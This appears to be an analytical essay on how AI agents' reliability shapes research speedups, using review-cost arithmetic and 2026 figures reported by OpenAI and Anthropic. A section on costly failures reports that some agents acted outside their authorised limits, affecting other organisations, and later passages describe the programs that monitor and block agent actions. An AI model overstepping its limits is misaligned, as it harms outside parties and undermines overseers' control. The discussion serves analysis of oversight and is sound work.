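Leo Gao, an AI researcher, has said that a tool that works 90 percent of the time isn't very useful for automation, because he spends too much time fixing its failures by hand. Such a tool seems good when he runs it a few times himself, but it breaks when he puts it into an automated sweep, a script that runs many experiments with different settings. Combining several such tools makes the problem worse. Getting from 90 to 99 or 99.9 percent is hard because things break in so many ways.

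A reply to Gao pointed out that a tool that works 90 percent of the time can be quite useful if a program can detect the failures. Someone collecting figures from websites, for example, could quickly write a crude script and look up by hand only the cases it misses. The counterargument was that even detectable failures are a nuisance, because effort rises steeply when a task goes from needing no human help to needing any. People who have to help often can build tools to make it easier or hand the job to someone else.

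The need for someone to handle failures is a better argument for a jump than the review threshold, because it adds a fixed amount of human time. Someone has to be available, notice the alert and remember how the experiment works, whether one run has failed or five. In a sweep of 200 independent runs, the chance that none fails is practically zero if each run succeeds 90 percent of the time, 13 percent at 99 percent and 82 percent at 99.9 percent. If the fixed time is large compared with the time each repair takes, most of the benefit of higher reliability comes between 99 and 99.9 percent. Even so, the average time people spend falls steeply rather than in a single step.

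Many sweeps can also tolerate missing runs. A researcher comparing 200 settings may ignore two that crashed, as long as the crashes aren't concentrated in the settings that matter.

### Why the total may still rise gradually

A group's tasks differ in how much harm a missed error would do, so the group would stop reviewing them at different times. With c = 0.27 and d = 0.8, it would stop at 92 percent success for tasks with L = 5 and at 99.3 percent for tasks with L = 50. Under a constant hazard rate, improving from the first threshold to the second takes about 3.7 doublings of the time horizon, or 15 months at four months per doubling and 26 months at seven. The group's total output would therefore rise in a series of small bends. Huang and colleagues found that averaging over tasks of varying difficulty similarly blurs the sharp boundaries in their model.

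People can also review some answers within a given kind of task and accept the rest unchecked. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence rating, and a rule could use the rating to decide whether to accept the answer or send it to a clinician. For each system, the study looked for the cheapest rule that reached a target accuracy, then tested that rule on new cases.

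Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 percent of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 percent. Reaching 76 percent with human help required a clinician to review 39.2 percent of cases for GPT-5.4 but only 29.6 percent for Sonnet 5. Two agents with nearly the same success rate can therefore need quite different amounts of supervision. As confidence ratings improve, the share of results that people review could fall gradually from everything to almost nothing, without crossing a threshold.

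Work that only people can do limits the gain further. If a fifth of a researcher's work can't be delegated, the overall speedup can't exceed a factor of 5. At 99 percent success, dropping review then raises the speedup on the delegated work from 3.5 to 10, but the overall speedup only from 2.3 to 3.6. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, tasks that AI can't do hold back economic growth more when other tasks are poor substitutes for them, and less when workers can move to them quickly. Researchers freed from reviewing could spend more time choosing experiments, which would ease the bottleneck without removing it.

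Computing power may run out before researchers' attention does. A group with 100 GPUs can run only 48 experiments a day if each needs 50 GPU-hours, so being able to supervise 114 doesn't help unless some of the tasks need little computing.

The remaining failures may also become harder to deal with. Kwa warns that rarer interventions may each take more work. If an agent needs help half as often but each intervention takes 1.5 times as long, the time spent helping falls by only a quarter. If each takes twice as long, it doesn't fall at all. If subtler errors raise L from 5 to 10, the success rate at which review stops being worthwhile also rises, from 92 to 96 percent.

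Kwa thinks estimating the speedup in research would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves when they use agents with different time horizons. Screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools could provide this data. He adds in his note for METR that none of METR's tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person. A time horizon of three years therefore wouldn't show whether an agent could work alone on a three-year project or would need as much feedback from a manager as a person does.

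### Failures that cost more than the task

So far, L has included only the hours that people lose to a wrong result. An unsupervised agent can also do something nobody authorised, and the damage may depend little on the size of the task. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside the limits set for them, in some cases affecting other organisations. The companies paused some training and evaluation runs and began to monitor others more closely.

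Even very rare incidents of this kind can cancel the savings. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 at a four-hour task leads to an incident that loses people 40,000 hours of work, equivalent to 500 people losing two weeks each. That adds an average of four hours to every attempt, which is the most that delegating could save. The success rate doesn't measure this risk, because an agent can complete its task correctly and still do something unauthorised along the way.

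Reviewing the result afterwards doesn't help much either, since the damage is already done. Preventing it requires limiting what the agent can access and monitoring it while it runs. A program can do most of the monitoring, but someone has to respond to its alarms. If it raises a false alarm in 2 percent of runs, a researcher with 160 runs a day would have about three to investigate. At 20 minutes each, investigating them would take about an hour, compared with the eight hours already needed to write instructions for 160 tasks.

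## What AI laboratories report about research done without human help

If the arithmetic holds in practice, researchers at laboratories that use agents heavily should delegate a lot of work and step in often, while overall progress speeds up only modestly until the agents are very reliable. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their own research that show a lot of delegation and frequent human involvement. The speedup is much harder to work out because neither company reports how much human time its delegated tasks saved.

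### OpenAI's research intern

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so an agent that often fails at such tasks, or needs help with them, could still meet it. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

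Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour workdays) for every workday of human labour, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure also includes time spent on failed attempts.

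At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, and those of the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its study of automatically scored research, these sums would buy 4 and 47 hours of a person's time. OpenAI presumably pays less for the computing than its customers do, so the agents don't have to save that many hours to be worthwhile.

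OpenAI estimated success rates by having another AI agent classify how tasks had ended. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The trend chart omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July for several task lengths, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

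The way OpenAI selected tasks could bias the success rates in either direction. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier to check, and agents tend to do better on those. But researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, so the July tasks may have been harder than January tasks of the same length, in which case the success rates would understate the agents' improvement.

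### How far the agents get alone

More than half of the 4 to 8 hour tasks involved an intervention, so even if every task had succeeded, fewer than half would have done so without help. Assuming a 70 percent success rate, fewer than 35 percent did. The agents' 50 percent horizon without help was therefore probably shorter than eight hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's cleaner tasks.

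This may understate what the agents could do alone, since a researcher might step in to change the goal or speed up an attempt that would have succeeded anyway. But OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks.

Naam estimates that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's tasks is much shorter, at about 16 minutes after his adjustments. OpenAI's chart groups tasks by estimated length, so any exact figure depends on those estimates and on how one interpolates between groups. The intervention figure allows a rough check. If agents complete 35 percent of six-hour tasks without help, a constant hazard rate would give an 80 percent horizon of about 75 minutes, while a log-logistic curve with Claude Opus 4.6's slope would give about 13 minutes. Naam's figure is plausible because it falls within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm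 it.

Frequent intervention can still allow a large speedup if each intervention is short. Suppose a task takes six hours by hand, instructions and review take a fraction c = 0.05 of that time, and the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time with some help. If the interventions add half an hour in total, c rises to 0.13 and the speedup is 3.0. If they add three hours, because the researcher has to work out each time what the agent has done, c rises to 0.55 and the speedup is 1.3. OpenAI reports how often people intervened but not how long it took them, so its figures are compatible with either speedup.

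### Anthropic's automation index

Later in September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) its Claude models do. The index uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The table uses figures from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, with the AL3 share calculated by subtraction.

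| Level | Claude's part in the work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | About 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, or nothing | Under 10% |

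The share of work that Claude leads was below 1 percent in February. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, date that figure to March instead. Either way, a rise to 26 percent in about half a year looks like the kind of jump some people expect from unsupervised running, but it could also come from gradual improvement. A task moves up to AL4 when Claude can do most of it from a high-level prompt, and many similar tasks might reach that level within a few months of each other.

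A person still supervises work at AL4, so the 26 percent doesn't measure unsupervised work either. Claude only has to complete "most of a task" to reach AL4, and the level doesn't show how many attempts failed first or how long supervision took.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might read a confident message about a finished experiment and credit Claude with work that a person later had to redo.

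If the percentages are shares of the time the work would take by hand, they can roughly indicate the speedup. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads takes people 5% as long as it would by hand, and everything else takes as long as before. The overall speedup is 1/(0.74 + 0.26 × 0.05), or 1.3. If the work at AL3 also takes half as long as it would by hand, the speedup rises to 2.3. Most of the gain would then come from work that people still direct closely, and the index doesn't measure how much time they save on it.

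Anthropic also has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Assuming it has 3,000 staff, that would be ten agents per person around the clock, compared with about one at OpenAI. The difference may only reflect how the two companies count, for example whether they include agents that are waiting for something.

No person could watch 30,000 agents, so other programs do almost all of the monitoring. One checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which around 50 reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two records per thousand, which implies that people see about one record in every one to two million. This monitoring is meant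 to catch dangerous behaviour, not research errors, so it can't replace the checks for data leakage or unfair baselines.

### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's reported gains get smaller as the measure gets closer to overall progress. Its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's code at more than 80 percent as of May 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the company's other figures. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But staff estimated they were only about four times as productive with Claude, in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks.

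Overall progress speeds up less than researchers' productivity does. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that progress would much more than double if researchers really worked about 40 times faster. Its guess is that working about 5 times faster would be enough to double progress.

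If overall progress grows as a fixed power of how fast researchers work, a fourfold gain in their speed would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood Research's. Neither organization published these factors, which come from fitting a simple power curve to each estimate. Both are far below four, partly because experiments still need computing power and training runs still take time.

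Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. But METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The overall gain could therefore become large before agents can work completely alone, even if it has been small so far.

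The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. OpenAI similarly expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, so it doesn't think overall progress will keep pace with its measures of agent use. High-level planning is still a minimal part of what its agents write.

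Work at OpenAI also shows some signs of speeding up. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers asked for less technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments because attendance had fallen. This saves time for the people who gave the help as well as those who asked for it, but a calculation based on one researcher's delegated task would miss the helpers' saved time.

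### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A laboratory's agents can help build better agents, which then help more. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

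The return to research is how much algorithms improve for each percent of growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing to train an equally capable model. The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They measure efficiency on a logarithmic scale and put the last term at about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.

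The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each index point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. At that rate, 7 points would raise productivity about 2.7-fold. Tripling efficiency would then supply nearly all the extra research effort needed to triple it again.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Even if Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive since then, the gain would average only 9 percent per point. To average 15 percent, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey, which wasn't limited to Anthropic's staff, work out to 2 to 4 percent per point.

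The threshold is sensitive to the assumed return to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with a lot of uncertainty. Using those values in the formula lowers the threshold from 15 percent per point to between 13 and 8 percent. At 8 percent, a true fourfold gain would already make feedback self-sustaining, so the conclusion that it isn't yet self-sustaining depends partly on that gain being an overestimate.

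An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase in the gain per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is rising. One possible reason is that, under the speedup formula, each extra point of success removes a larger share of the remaining human time as agents improve. But as agents approach perfect reliability, each index point may add fewer points of success.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the gain per point, based on the share of a laboratory's R&D spending that goes to running agents. Older data suggest that one index point helps research as much as roughly 15 to 30 percent more agents would. Multiplying that percentage by the spending share gives the gain in total research effort. To reach the threshold, the share would have to be about half at the 30 percent estimate and all of R&D spending at the 15 percent estimate. No laboratory publishes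 the share, but it's rising quickly at OpenAI, which reported that the part of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

### Good at optimising, weaker at debugging

Agents' strengths are also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the companies' system cards that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

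This seems to conflict with OpenAI's empty office hours, but researchers probably bring mostly common problems there, such as a faulty configuration, while the test consists of difficult faults in research code. Agents could remove most requests for help and still fail on the faults that delay a project for days.

A weakness in one part of the work can limit the gains from another. Suppose a laboratory uses half its training computing on each of two processes, and AI makes the first ten times as efficient. The same work then takes 55% as much computing, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. However much further AI improves the first process, that factor can't exceed 2 until the second improves too. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making models run more efficiently,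 and less where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures.

Judgement about what to try next may be less of an obstacle than OpenAI's figures on planning suggest. In Anthropic's own comparison of Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. However, choosing the better next step doesn't show that a model can run a project from start to finish.

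### What the companies would need to record

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be combined because they measure different things. If an agent completes a six-hour task after two corrections, OpenAI counts it as a success with interventions. Anthropic might rate the same task AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely a person directed the agent. Both companies also produce their own figures, and Chan and colleagues describe such voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven.

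To test the argument about reliability, a laboratory would have to record both the success rate and the human time for the same tasks. For each delegated task, it would need an estimate of how long a person would take to do it by hand, the minutes people spent on instructions, interventions and review, the result, and any errors found later. It could then calculate c, the detection rate and the time lost to missed errors directly, and check whether the speedup rises as steeply as the formula predicts.

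Even then, researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the time saved on those tasks would overstate what agents could save on the rest. Assigning tasks to agents at random would avoid this. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomized trial to measure how much researchers gain from a more capable model. They also suggest a cheaper survey to assess whether a lack of computing power holds back research. It would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

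Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own employees have. If the evaluators graded 400 randomly chosen delegated tasks by hand, they could estimate a success rate near 80 percent to within about 4 percentage points.
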